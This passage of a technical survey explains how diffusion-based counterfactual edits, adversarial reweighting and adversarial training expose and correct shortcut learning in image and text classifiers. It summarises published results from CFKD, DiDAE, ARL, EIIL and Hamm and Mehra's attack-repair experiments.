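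### Editing an image until the prediction changes

A counterfactual explanation answers a slightly different question: what is the smallest plausible change to this picture that would give it another label? With $y'$ for the other label, the task is

$$\min_{x'}\; L(\theta, x', y') + \lambda\,\lVert x' - x\rVert \quad \text{where } x' \text{ is a plausible image}$$

Without the plausibility condition on the right, this is a targeted adversarial example. Recent methods use a diffusion model to determine what counts as plausible. Such a model learns to remove noise from photographs, and can then turn pure noise into a realistic picture by removing a little noise at a time over many steps.

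A typical method adds enough noise to the original photograph to obscure its details, then uses the diffusion model to remove the noise. During denoising, the classifier's gradient steers the image towards the other label, while a penalty keeps it close to the original. The diffusion model is never trained against the classifier, so this is again a search through a ready-made generator. It is slow because the search must be repeated for each input.

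*Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) lists what a good counterfactual needs. The change should be small but visible, each counterfactual should alter a single concept, and a set of them should cover everything the classifier uses. These aims can conflict when a classifier relies equally on two features, because its prediction may flip only when both change, and the edit then no longer isolates either.

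Several newer methods try to control where or what the search edits. *MaskDiME* (2026) uses the classifier's gradients to confine changes to regions that matter for the decision. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) argues that such gradient guidance is fragile because it needs a classifier that works on noisy images. Its method instead builds a classifier into the generator and lets the user switch named concepts on and off. This avoids the fragile guidance, but the edits then explain the built-in classifier, so they are little use for testing an existing one.

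### A teacher who sorts the edits

A counterfactual only reveals a fault if the true label stayed the same, and someone has to judge whether it did. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) gives this job to a "teacher". Suppose a hair-color classifier has learned to associate blond hair with women. A search for an edit that changes its prediction from "blond" to "not blond" may turn a blond woman into a blond man. The hair is still blond, so the teacher marks the edit as false, and the edited image goes into the training data with the label "blond". If the hair did turn dark, the new prediction is correct and the edit is discarded. The search starts again after retraining.

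The method, counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD), gets its edits from SCE, a diffusion-based search. Bender and colleagues tested CFKD on five datasets. In the first four, the cue strongly matched the label (a correlation setting of 0.96) and 1,000 images were available. The score is the average accuracy over four groups (each class with and without the cue), so a classifier that uses only the cue gets 50%.

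| Task | Misleading cue | Before | Best of five other methods | CFKD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square | Background brightness | 51.1% | 78.6% | 94.5% |
| Smiling or not | Copyright tag | 51.3% | 68.7% | 79.6% |
| Blond or not | Gender | 72.7% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
| Tumour in a tissue image | Hospital | 55.3% | 81.3% | 78.7% |
| Type of ovarian follicle in rats | Follicle size | 65.9% | 79.8% | 83.9% |

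The follicle task is the most realistic because the cue occurs naturally in the images. Biologists distinguish the two types by the layers of cells around the egg, but one type is usually bigger, and size alone gives the right answer for 82% of the 1,507 images. Size would also be hard for a lens to remove, and a heat map could not display it. The edits changed the size of the follicle before the correction and the inner cells after it.

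Bender and colleagues say that CFKD was at a disadvantage because the other methods received perfect labels for the cue. But in most of the experiments CFKD's teacher was an "oracle", a classifier trained on data from which the researchers had removed the artificial correlation. That is also a lot of help, and anyone who had such a classifier could simply use it instead. A human teacher also improved the classifier, though the researchers tried this only on the squares, with a weaker cue. A teacher who answered at random reduced the classifier to guessing, which shows that wrong judgements do harm but not how much right ones add. A better control for that is plain augmentation with a diffusion model, which reached only 54.9% on the squares and 63.1% on the smiles and had no effect on the other three tasks.

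The choice of search method strongly affected which flaws were found. With an older method called ACE, CFKD corrected the copyright tag almost as well as with SCE (79.4% against 79.6%), but the result on the squares didn't improve, staying at 51.1%. ACE penalizes the total change to the pixels, which favors changing the small tag over the large background. Bender and colleagues list a bias towards features with few pixels among the faults of the older methods. The lens has the same bias, and a realistic generator doesn't remove it as long as the search still penalizes total pixel change.

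### Ranking thousands of possible cues

SCE needs about 50 seconds per edit, which is too slow for trying thousands of possible cues. *Visual Disentangled Diffusion Autoencoders* (Bender and Morik, 2026) proposed a much faster method, DiDAE, and *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (Bender, Kunz and colleagues, 2026) extended it in October. DiDAE makes a standard set of edits and checks which of them change the classifier's answer, rather than searching each image with gradients.

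DiDAE starts from a frozen encoder such as CLIP, a widely used network that turns a picture into a list of numbers $z$. A dictionary supplies directions $v_k$ in the space of these lists, each of which ideally stands for one concept. (For ImageNet they used a public dictionary with 6,144 directions.) An edit moves the picture along one direction:

$$z' = z + (c_k' - c_k)\,v_k$$

Here $c_k$ is the amount of concept $k$ in the picture, and $c_k'$ is the highest or lowest amount found in a set of real images. A diffusion model trained to draw pictures from such lists then turns $z'$ into a picture. The model is trained to produce faithful pictures, not to fool a classifier, so DiDAE contains no challenger either.

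To save time, the method first fits a linear approximation of the classifier, $P(z) = w^\top z + b$, and skips edits that can't cross its boundary. For example, if $P(z)$ is 2 and each unit along $v_k$ lowers it by 0.5, the edit has to move 4 units. If real images allow only 3, the method skips it. Each remaining edit has to pass two tests. The real classifier must change its prediction on the generated image, and encoding that image must show that concept $k$ moved in the intended direction. The number of edits that pass both tests determines the ranking.

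The second round of checking changes the order considerably. Bender and colleagues planted a shortcut in a classifier of fireboats and lifeboats by filtering the training images so that a water jet revealed the class. The approximation predicted 444 flips for the water jet and 309 for a direction automatically named "hertfordshire". After drawing and checking, 92 flips remained for the water jet and 4 for "hertfordshire".

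They applied the ranking to four classifiers, then had a teacher mark the spurious directions and retrained with CFKD:

| Task | Spurious cue among the top directions | Group accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the number 128 in the picture? | The number 713 (planted) | 74% | 87% |
| Crocodile or lizard | Surroundings | 57% | 64% |
| Freight car or passenger car | Rail tracks, graffiti | 96.4% | 97.2% |
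| Fireboat or lifeboat | Water jet (planted) | 95.5% | 98.1% |

Only the freight car result resembles real use, because nobody had planted a cue. The ranking returned graffiti, which earlier researchers had reported for this class, and rail tracks, which Bender and colleagues describe as new.

DiDAE is clearly faster, at 48 edits per second on the squares and 14 on faces, but it is not better on every test. The two versions report "gain", the share of the remaining error that CFKD removes when it uses a given method's edits. On the squares, SCE had a gain of 90.6 and the October version of DiDAE had 77.0. On blond hair, DiDAE rose from 20.4 in January to 35.5 in October, compared with 23.4 for SCE. The January version chose how far to move each picture without accounting for what real images contain, and it used a step that loses fine detail. The October version changed both.

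### When the generator is at fault

Every method in this section that generates new content depends on a second model, so a flip in the classifier's prediction may result from that model's error rather than the classifier's. The edit may have changed the true label, or something besides the named feature.

Changes to the true label are the easier problem, because people can see them. A tester who looks at the picture can discard borderline cases such as a bicycle without wheels or a crane with a pufferfish's markings. Casper and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the classifier disagrees with an observer such as a human, and CFKD includes a separate step for that judgement. Judging every edit takes a lot of work, however. With DiDAE, the teacher judges each direction once instead of each edit. That worked on the squares (a gain of 80.1, against 79.2 for an oracle that judged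 every edit), but on blond hair the gain fell from 32.7 to 20.9, because some edits along a direction changed the hair and others didn't. In the ImageNet experiments, the human teacher was the paper's first author.

Unintended changes are harder to notice. A generator learns the correlations in its training photographs. Suppose most of the blond people in them are women, so that an edit that changes gender by one unit also changes hair colour by half a unit. If a sound classifier uses only hair colour, with a weight of 2, the "gender" edit shifts its score by $2 \times 0.5 = 1$. That may be enough to change its answer, and the tester then wrongly concludes that it relies on gender. The opposite error is also possible, because a classifier that uses only gender will respond to a "hair" edit and appear sound. Bender and colleagues report that edits from an earlier diffusion method change hair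 colour, gender and makeup together.

As a safeguard, DiDAE moves along one direction at a time and then checks that the intended concept changed. This is an improvement, but the check doesn't require the other concepts to stay the same. On ImageNet they often changed too, and the "tracks" edits tended to recompose the whole scene instead of adding rails to it.

A generator can also hide an ordinary adversarial pattern in a realistic picture. The usual check is to train a second classifier from scratch to imitate the first and count only edits that change both classifiers' answers, since a pattern tailored to one set of weights should fail on another. On blond hair, 96.5% of SCE's edits and 58.9% of DiDAE's passed this check. But many of SCE's edits added masks and strange textures to the faces. Adversarial patterns can transfer between classifiers, so agreement between two classifiers is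 weak evidence that a person would find an edit meaningful.

For that reason, Bender and colleagues put more weight on gain, which they measure on real, held-out photographs. They argue that a classifier learns nothing from meaningless patterns, so if retraining on the edits helps with real images, the edits must have involved meaningful features. This argument is convincing for a method as a whole but less useful for judging a single finding, because gain also depends on the teacher and is measured for all the edits together.

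The best way to check a single finding is to take the generator out of the test, as the copy/paste attack does, or to look for natural photographs that already contain the cue. For example, many of the "tracks" edits left no railway car in the picture, and the classifier called the empty track a freight car. But it had only two labels, so it had to choose one of them. On real photographs with tracks, it got 1 of 28 freight cars and 1 of 17 passenger cars wrong. The repair raised average group accuracy by 0.8 points, slightly less than getting one more of those 28 freight cars right would. The classifier probably does lean towards "freight car" when there are rails in the picture, but on this evidence the bias causes very few errors on real photographs.

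## Challengers that choose examples instead of altering them

A challenger can also leave every input unchanged and decide only how much each example counts. It raises the classifier's average error by giving more weight to the examples the classifier gets wrong. This method has no generator that could introduce errors, and it directly tests for failure on a subgroup.

Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% on a group that makes up 90% of the examples and 50% on a group that makes up the other 10%. Its average error is $0.9 \times 5 + 0.1 \times 50 = 9.5\%$. If the challenger raises the small group's share of the total weight to one half, the average becomes $0.5 \times 5 + 0.5 \times 50 = 27.5\%$. Each example in the small group now counts five times as much as before, and each of the others counts a little over half as much. If both groups had an error rate of 9.5%, changing their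 shares would not change the average.

In the general objective, the perturbation gives way to a weight $r_\phi$ for each of the $n$ examples:

$$\max_{\phi}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_\phi(x_i, y_i)\, L(\theta, x_i, y_i) \quad \text{with} \quad r_\phi \geq 0, \quad \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_\phi(x_i, y_i) = 1$$

Without a further limit, the challenger does best by putting all its weight on the single worst example, which reveals very little about the classifier. Requiring it to spread the weight over more examples doesn't fully solve this. Suppose there are 1,000 examples in the same proportions, so that the classifier gets 95 wrong, and the challenger must spread its weight evenly over at least 100. If it can pick examples freely, it picks all 95 errors and 5 others, for an error rate of 95%, which only shows that the classifier makes mistakes. If it has to pick whole groups, it picks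 the small one and the error rate is only 50%, but the tester learns where the classifier is weak.

### Adversarially Reweighted Learning

Lahoti, Beutel and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness without Demographics through Adversarially Reweighted Learning*, wanted to improve a classifier for its worst-served groups without knowing anyone's race or sex. Their method, ARL, trains an adversary that receives each person's remaining features and the correct label, and returns a number $f_\phi$ between 0 and 1. The weight is

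$$r_i = 1 + \frac{f_\phi(x_i, y_i)}{\bar{f}_\phi}$$

where $\bar{f}_\phi$ is the average of $f_\phi$ over the whole dataset. The second term averages 1, so half of the total weight always stays evenly spread and the adversary distributes the other half. If $f_\phi$ is 1 for the 10 examples in the small group and 0 for the other 90, the weights are 11 and 1, and the weighted error is 29.75%. The two networks take turns. The classifier updates its parameters to lower the weighted loss, and the adversary then updates its own to raise it.

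The formula would still let the adversary put half of the weight on one mislabelled person, but the adversary's low capacity prevents this. Lahoti and colleagues found that a linear adversary worked best on their small datasets, whereas the classifier had two hidden layers. A linear adversary computes a weighted sum of the features and the label, so it can't single out a point in the middle of the data. If it raises the weight of one point, it also raises the weight of everything further along in the same direction.

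As a result, the adversary gains little from isolated errors. Suppose a region has 100 examples, of which one is mislabelled and has a loss of 4.6, while the other 99 have a loss of 0.1. The region's average loss is only 0.145. In a region where the classifier gets half of the examples wrong, with the same two losses, the average is 2.35, so the adversary gains far more from it. A person can read a description of this second region from the adversary's coefficients, for example "few years of education, but a high income".

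A low-capacity adversary also misses some real weaknesses. A classifier that judges birds by their background fails on waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. A linear adversary given the background and the label can isolate either group, but no straight boundary separates both groups from the birds in their usual habitats.

Lahoti and colleagues tested ARL on three datasets and measured AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing scores 0.5. These are the scores for the worst of the groups formed by race and sex, averaged over ten runs:

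| Dataset | Prediction | Ordinary training | Weights based on loss alone | ARL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 40,701 people | Income above $50,000 | 0.867 | 0.869 | 0.881 |
| LSAC, 27,479 people | Passing the bar exam | 0.790 | 0.683 | 0.798 |
| COMPAS, 7,215 people | Re-arrest within two years | 0.674 | 0.616 | 0.658 |

The middle column gives the better of two versions of an earlier method. ARL's gains for the worst group were small, and on COMPAS ARL did worse than ordinary training. The score for Black women, the smallest group in the Adult data, improved the most, from 0.875 to 0.942.

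The weights suggest that much of this came from the income label rather than from race or sex. On the Adult data, the adversary gave high weights to misclassified people, but also to the 23% with high incomes, even those the classifier got right. When the adversary received only race and sex, the score for Black women was 0.879, and adding the income label raised it to 0.907. A tester hoping to identify a demographic group would therefore mostly have learned that high incomes were rare in the data.

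### A language model as the second player

ARL is a form of distributionally robust optimization (DRO), which trains a classifier to minimize its highest expected loss over a set of distributions close to the training data. One can think of this as a game in which a second player picks the distribution. *Modeling the Second Player in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2021) made that player a generative model $q_\phi(x, y)$, here a language model that assigns a probability to a text together with its label.

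They start with two copies of the language model, both fitted to the training data, and keep one, $q_0$, fixed. An example's weight is

$$r_\phi(x, y) = \frac{q_\phi(x, y)}{q_0(x, y)}$$

so a text that the adversary considers twice as probable as the fixed copy does counts double. The classifier trains only on real texts, which protects it from anything absurd that the language model might write.

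Directly maximizing the classifier's loss made training unstable, so the adversary instead minimizes

$$-\frac{1}{Z}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[e^{L(\theta, x, y)/\tau}\, \log q_\phi(x, y)\Big]$$

where $Z$ is the average of the exponential weights. This is ordinary language-model training, except that texts on which the classifier has a high loss count more. The temperature $\tau$ sets how much more. At $\tau = 1$, a text with a loss of 4.6 counts 90 times as much as one with a loss of 0.1. In effect, the adversary learns to imitate the texts that the classifier handles badly.

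To test the method, Michel and colleagues added "so ," to the start of 95% of the negative film reviews in a training set and 5% of the positive ones. They then measured accuracy in the four groups defined by the label and whether the cue was present. Ordinary training gave 95.1% accuracy on average but only 2.2% in the worst group, so the classifier was relying almost entirely on the cue. The language-model adversary raised worst-group accuracy to 35.0% but lowered the average to 84.2%. A method that was given the groups reached 67.7% in the worst group.

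Replacing the transformer with a small LSTM, which was much worse at predicting text, worked at least as well, giving a worst-group accuracy of 43.7%. The adversary clearly didn't need to write convincing reviews, though the results varied too much between runs to show that weaker language models are better.

*Distributionally Robust Models with Parametric Likelihood Ratios* (Michel, Hashimoto and Neubig, 2022) replaced the generative challenger with a network that scores each example, and a softmax turns the scores into weights within each batch. This raised worst-group accuracy on the reviews to 50.7%. On 100,000 tweets labelled for toxicity, with groups that depended partly on dialect, worst-group accuracy reached 53.5%, compared with 30.3% for the language-model challenger and 19.6% for ordinary training.

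For the reviews, this adversary was as large as the classifier, which seems to contradict the argument for low-capacity adversaries. Michel and colleagues suggest that updating both networks at the same time keeps the adversary from reaching its best response. In a small experiment, worst-group accuracy fell when they gave the adversary extra training steps, and fell further for larger adversaries. Limiting the adversary's training time may therefore have much the same effect as limiting its number of parameters.

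### Splitting the data where a cue changes its meaning

*Environment Inference for Invariant Learning* (Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel, 2020) uses an adversary that sorts examples into two "environments" instead of weighting them by their loss. It searches for a split in which the classifier's evidence predicts different labels in the two environments. For a classifier that judges birds by their background, the most damaging split puts birds in their usual habitat in one environment and the rest in the other. Water then always indicates a waterbird in the first environment and a landbird in the second.

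Their method, EIIL, works in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and freeze it.
2. Give each example $i$ a probability $q_i(e)$ of belonging to environment $e$, and adjust these probabilities to make the frozen classifier's evidence as inconsistent as possible between environments.
3. Train a new classifier that has to work well in both environments.

The second step measures inconsistency by multiplying the classifier's score by a number $w$, which starts at 1, and asking how fast the loss in each environment would change with $w$:

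$$\Big\lVert \nabla_{w}\, \frac{1}{n}\sum_i q_i(e)\, L\big(w \cdot \Phi(x_i),\, y_i\big) \Big\rVert_{\,w=1}$$

where $\Phi(x_i)$ is the frozen classifier's score. In the environment where the background matches the bird, a classifier that uses the background could lower its loss by being more confident. In the other, it should be less confident or even reverse its answers. A large gradient therefore means that the classifier's evidence is misleading about how sure it should be.

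Each example has its own probability, so the adversary can't sort new examples and isn't strictly a challenger network. *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning* (2023) trains a network to do the sorting, alternating its training with the classifier's.

An inferred split can be much sharper than one chosen by people. In a standard dataset of coloured handwritten digits, colour matches the label in 80% of the images in one training environment, 90% in the other, and only 10% of the test images. The two training environments therefore differ by 10 percentage points, and splitting the training images by whether colour and label match raises the difference to 100. An ordinary classifier had 13.8% test accuracy, one trained with the original environments had 65.5%, and one trained with environments inferred by EIIL had 68.4%. The ceiling was 75%, because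 a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong.

Waterbirds is a dataset of photographed birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. EIIL sorted most of the landbirds shown on water and waterbirds shown on land into the same environment. It raised worst-group accuracy from 60.3% to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method that knew the groups. The split worked better when the frozen classifier had not finished training. Creager and colleagues think this is because networks learn easy features such as background colour first. Another reason may be that the fully trained classifier got every training photograph right, which left little error to sort by. For the same reason, a tester who weights or sorts examples to diagnose a finished classifier should probably use held-out data.

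Creager and colleagues also compared EIIL with ARL on a version of the Adult data in which race and sex predicted income one way in training and the opposite way in testing. Test accuracy was 31.1% with ordinary training, 61.3% with ARL and 78.8% with EIIL. The test suits EIIL, which is designed to find cues whose relationship to the label reverses, so the result doesn't show that EIIL is better at finding groups that are hard to classify for other reasons.

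### What weights can find that edits miss

A weight applies to a whole example, so exposing reliance on a background is no harder than exposing reliance on a logo, and the lens's bias towards compact cues disappears. Weights can also expose a group on which the classifier fails because the group has few training examples or because its features relate differently to the label. In those cases, there is no cue for a lens to erase.

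However, choosing examples gives a less specific finding than altering them. If a challenger gives high weights to waterbirds on land, the cause could be the background, the lighting or the species in those photographs. Changing only the background would help separate these explanations.

### Mislabelled examples

Label noise is the most obvious threat to these methods, because a mislabelled example looks like an error even when the classifier's answer is right. Michel and colleagues (2022) replaced 10% of the labels in the film reviews with random ones, which should have left about 5% of them wrong. Methods that set each example's weight from its loss lost about 20 points of average accuracy, while the trained adversary lost about 5. This fits the idea that a network has trouble picking out scattered errors. With half of the labels randomized, every method fell to chance.

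Lahoti and colleagues found a smaller difference when they flipped labels in the Adult data. ARL and the loss-based method performed about equally well until more than 20% of the labels were wrong, when the loss-based method's performance dropped sharply. They had set that method's minimum group size to 20%, so above that level, mislabelled examples alone could fill the group it focused on.

Label noise can even help EIIL. With 25% of the digit labels wrong, colour predicted the label better than shape did, so the frozen classifier used colour and the split exposed its reliance on colour. When fewer than 10% were wrong, the classifier used shape, and EIIL failed. Splitting the data by whether shape and label agree would separate correctly labelled digits from mislabelled ones, and training a classifier to work equally well on both groups would teach it to ignore shape.

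Low capacity doesn't help when label noise is concentrated in one group. Suppose a classifier has a 30% error rate in group A, all of it unavoidable because of random labelling errors, and a 10% error rate in group B, whose labels are clean. An adversary that maximizes loss will focus on A, where the classifier can't improve. Subtracting the lowest achievable error rate from each group's actual rate leaves 0 points for A and 10 for B, which correctly shows that the fixable errors are in B. This correction requires an estimate of the lowest achievable error rate for every group.

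Hastings, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness*, avoid training a separate model for each group to get these estimates. For a predictor $h$, their adversary chooses a function $f$ of the input alone to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,2\,(y - h(x))\,f(x) - f(x)^2\,\big]$$

Because $f$ can't depend on the label, random variation in $y$ cancels on average. If the adversary can represent any function, its best choice is the gap between $h(x)$ and the true average label for that input, and the maximum of its objective is the average squared gap. The adversary therefore gains nothing by choosing examples whose labels are merely noisy.

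### Groups that are small, hidden or absent

This kind of challenger can only find groups that it can recognize from its inputs. Lahoti and colleagues tested this by training a linear model to predict race from the other features and the label. The model was right 90% of the time on Adult, 94% on LSAC and 61% on COMPAS, the dataset where ARL didn't help the worst group. These figures are hard to interpret without each group's size, since always guessing "white" would be right 90% of the time if nine in ten people were white.

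Sorting the data into environments has a similar limit. *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023) gives an example with two cues. The parameter linking the reliable cue to the label is 0.2 in both environments, while the parameter for the misleading cue is 0.1 in one and 0.3 in the other. Pooling the environments makes both parameters 0.2, so there is no way to tell from the data which cue is reliable. In the paper's experiments, two existing inference methods did worse than ordinary training.

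Reweighting examples cannot add a group that is missing from the data. If every waterbird had been photographed on water, a challenger could not have found the classifier's reliance on water by choosing among those photographs, but editing the background could have exposed it.

### How the limit decides what counts as a group

Both papers by Michel and colleagues limit the adversary with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which for weights $r$ that average 1 is the average of $r \ln r$. Spreading all the weight evenly over a fraction $\alpha$ of the data gives a divergence of $\ln(1/\alpha)$. With the groups of 90 and 10 examples, putting all the weight on the small group gives $\ln 10 \approx 2.30$, while raising its share of the weight to one half gives about 0.51. When choosing which version of the classifier to keep, the 2021 paper rejected adversaries above $\ln 10$, which excludes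 any adversary that puts all its weight on a group smaller than 10% of the data.

The 2022 paper compared several limits on weights that depend only on the loss. The $\chi^2$ limit restricts the squared departure of the weights from 1, and CVaR averages the loss over a fixed fraction of the worst examples. The figures are worst-group accuracies:

| Method | Film reviews | Toxic tweets | Waterbirds | Blond or dark hair |
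|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 2.2% | 19.6% | 68.3% | 40.3% |
| Loss-based weights, $\chi^2$ | 4.7% | 15.7% | 68.5% | 41.8% |
| Loss-based weights, CVaR | 24.4% | 11.2% | 44.7% | 36.0% |
| Loss-based weights, KL | 28.1% | 17.5% | 72.2% | 43.3% |
| Trained adversary, KL | 50.7% | 53.5% | 73.5% | 55.8% |
| Groups known in training | 67.7% | 55.2% | 85.6% | 89.2% |

The choice of limit matters, since CVaR helped on the reviews and did serious harm on Waterbirds. But with the same KL limit, a trained adversary beat loss-based weights on all four datasets, by 1 to 36 points. The range of weightings an adversary can represent seems to matter at least as much as the limit placed on it.

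Batch size also placed an unintended limit on the adversary in the hair experiment. Blond men made up 0.85% of the training data, and the adversary distributed its weight within batches of 32, so about three batches in four would have contained no blond man. This may help to explain why the trained adversary fell so far short of the method that was given the group labels.

In *Aligning Distributionally Robust Optimization with Practical Deep Learning Needs*, Feoktistov, Ignashin and colleagues (2025) use a KL penalty to keep the weights from collapsing onto a single group. They warn against computing the exact worst-case weights at every step, because a high loss early in training may only mean that the classifier hasn't learned much yet. Their optimizer, ALSO, adjusts the weights gradually, and they report that it outperformed ordinary training and earlier DRO methods on tasks that included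 unbalanced and tabular data. ALSO learns a separate weight for each example or predefined group, and has no network that could discover regions of the data that nobody had defined in advance.

A KL limit also rules out inventing missing examples, because the divergence is infinite if the adversary gives any probability to something that the data distribution excludes. *Generative Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Zhang, Li and Jin, 2026) instead uses the Sinkhorn divergence, which measures roughly how far one set of samples would have to move to match another. This divergence can stay finite for examples outside the data. The adversary is a generator from a chosen family, and it needs only samples, not probabilities. Such a generator could in principle add waterbirds on land to a dataset that had none, but a person would again have to check that the generated birds were still waterbirds.

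## Training the challenger and the classifier against each other

Once a challenger has exposed a weakness, an obvious next step is to train the classifier on the challenger's output. The classifier may then stop relying on the cue in question, and the challenger has to find another. Joint training repeats this exchange many times. Write

$$F(\theta, \phi) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta, G_\phi(x), y)\big]$$

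for the classifier's average loss under attack. Any rise in $F$ is a gain for the challenger and an equal setback for the classifier, which makes this a two-player zero-sum game. A typical loop looks like this:

1. Draw a batch of labelled inputs and run them through the challenger.
2. Hold $\theta$ fixed and take one or more steps $\phi \leftarrow \phi + \sigma\, \partial F/\partial \phi$.
3. Perturb the batch with the updated challenger, usually leaving some inputs clean.
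4. Hold $\phi$ fixed and take a step $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\, \partial F/\partial \theta$.
5. Go back to step 1 with a new batch.

Reweighting adversaries use the same loop but change the weights of examples instead of editing them. Researchers can also train each network for much longer before switching to the other, so that each round is a complete attack followed by a complete repair. Neither version guarantees that the two networks will converge.

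### Going round in circles

*Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves that the exchange can go on forever even for a linear classifier. In its setup, there are two labels, $y = 1$ and $y = -1$, and each feature averages $\mu$ for one label and $-\mu$ for the other. The paper calls a feature non-robust if the attacker's budget $\epsilon$ is at least $\mu$, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse the difference between the two averages.

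A classifier trained on clean data gives a positive weight to a feature with $\mu = 0.1$. An attacker with a budget of 0.3 does best to move the feature by 0.3 against the label, which lowers its average for $y = 1$ to $-0.2$. A classifier retrained on this data gives the feature a negative weight. The attacker then does best to push the feature the other way, which raises the average to 0.4, and the next classifier makes the weight positive again. Mixing in an equal number of clean examples would not stop the flipping in this one-feature case, since the average after the first attack would still be $-0.05$.

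If the data have enough non-robust features and the training objective penalizes large weights strongly enough, the classifier's weights never converge. The game still has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither side benefits by changing its choice alone. Suppose the attacker moves the feature by only 0.1, so that its average is zero for both labels. The feature then carries no useful signal, and the classifier's best weight for it is zero. At that weight, the attacker gains nothing by moving the feature further. Balcan and colleagues show that the classifier ignores the non-robust features in every equilibrium of this game. Alternating best replies do not reach this equilibrium because the attacker's best reply to any non-zero weight is to use the whole budget.

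A classifier can reach a robust solution by anticipating the attack instead of reacting to the last one. For a linear classifier with weights $w$, the worst perturbation has a simple formula, and substituting it into the loss gives

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 - y\,w^\top x + \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1\big)$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. Each unit of weight on the example feature now gains 0.1 on average and costs 0.3, so the classifier does best to leave the weight at zero.

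The proof of non-convergence assumes that the challenger and the classifier each reach their best response to the other before the other is updated. Training may oscillate less if the two alternate small steps.

### Minimax points and saddle points

Some games have no resting point at all. Suppose a classifier can rely on either texture or colour, and a challenger can disguise one of them, with these error rates:

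| | Challenger disguises texture | Challenger disguises colour |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier relies on texture | 40% | 5% |
| Classifier relies on colour | 5% | 30% |

In each of the four cells, one side would do better by switching, so the two chase each other around the table. A saddle point would be a pair $(\theta^*, \phi^*)$ for which

$$F(\theta^*, \phi) \;\leq\; F(\theta^*, \phi^*) \;\leq\; F(\theta, \phi^*)$$

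for every other $\theta$ and $\phi$, and this table has none. It does have a minimax point, the choice with the lowest error after the challenger's best reply. A classifier that must commit first should rely on colour and accept an error rate of 30%. If the challenger had to commit first, the classifier could hold the error to 5%.

Hamm and Mehra argue that defenders should aim for the minimax point, because an attacker can often study a classifier after its release. Plain alternation treats the two sides symmetrically and looks for local saddle points, so it may end up somewhere else. To correct for this, they make the classifier allow for the challenger's next step. If the challenger moves by $\sigma\, \partial F/\partial \phi$, then to a first approximation

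$$F\Big(\theta,\; \phi + \sigma \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi}\Big) \;\approx\; F(\theta, \phi) + \sigma \Big\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi} \Big\rVert^2$$

The squared gradient measures how much the challenger stands to gain. The classifier therefore minimizes

$$F(\theta, \phi) + \frac{\gamma}{2} \Big\lVert \frac{\partial F}{\partial \phi} \Big\rVert^2$$

with $\gamma$ setting the weight of this sensitivity penalty. For gradient attacks such as FGSM, which have no parameters $\phi$, they penalize the gradient with respect to the altered images instead. Like the formula for the linear classifier, the penalty builds the attacker's reply into the loss, but it looks only one small step ahead.

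### Eighty rounds of attack and repair

Before testing the penalty, Hamm and Mehra ran the simplest form of the game on MNIST. They attacked a classifier with FGSM, retrained it on an equal mixture of clean and attacked digits, attacked the new classifier, and so on for 80 rounds. They kept the attacked images from earlier rounds, which makes it possible to see what each classifier had forgotten. These are the error rates at a budget of 0.3, on a pixel scale of −1 to 1:

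| Classifier | Images from round 1 | Images from round 2 | Images from round 80 | Fresh FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98.3% | 56.6% | 8.7% | 98.3% |
| After 1 round | 1.5% | 89.2% | 8.0% | 89.2% |
| After 2 rounds | 84.1% | 1.7% | 5.8% | 76.4% |
| After 80 rounds | 35.2% | 11.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Small alternating steps | 13.0% | 7.7% | 4.7% | 3.4% |
| Small alternating steps with penalty | 6.2% | 14.4% | 4.5% | 3.6% |

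One round of retraining almost eliminated errors on the first attack, but most of them returned after the next round. After eighty rounds, the classifier made far fewer errors, but it still misclassified 35.2% of the digits altered by the first attack. With a perturbation budget of 0.4, it misclassified 68.8% of those digits, but only 3.1% of newly generated FGSM examples.

Images made for a different classifier did much more damage than images made for this one, even though a competent attack on a known classifier should do at least as well as one borrowed from elsewhere. Retraining had probably made the gradient at a clean digit a poor guide to the most damaging direction, so the low error on FGSM images made for the retrained classifier overstates the improvement.

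Under the most damaging attack, training in small alternating steps led to a lower error rate than 80 complete rounds at three of the four budgets. Adding the penalty lowered this error further at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 (at 0.4, from 35.5% to 22.1%) but raised it slightly at 0.3. On CIFAR-10, more rounds didn't reliably help. At a budget of 0.05, fresh FGSM attacks caused 58.8% errors after 40 rounds and 53.3% after one, while at 0.08 they caused fewer errors after 40 rounds than after one.

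### Why one hardening leaves another attack open

Hamm and Mehra also trained classifiers jointly with a trained attack network, again using the penalty, and then tried both kinds of attack on both kinds of classifier. In each case they made a fresh FGSM attack, or trained a fresh attack network, for the classifier in question. The budgets below are 0.2 for MNIST and 0.08 for CIFAR-10:

| Classifier | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, attack network | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, attack network |
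|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 93.3% | 99.9% | 82.3% | 68.5% |
| Hardened against gradient attacks | 2.7% | 95.6% | 46.2% | 60.7% |
| Hardened against the attack network | 10.9% | 1.0% | 77.5% | 26.6% |

On MNIST, a classifier hardened against the network was also well protected from FGSM, but one hardened against gradient attacks had almost no protection from the network. The paper suggests that network attacks therefore partly subsume gradient attacks. Its CIFAR-10 results don't support this, because the network-hardened classifier was nearly as vulnerable to FGSM as the undefended one.

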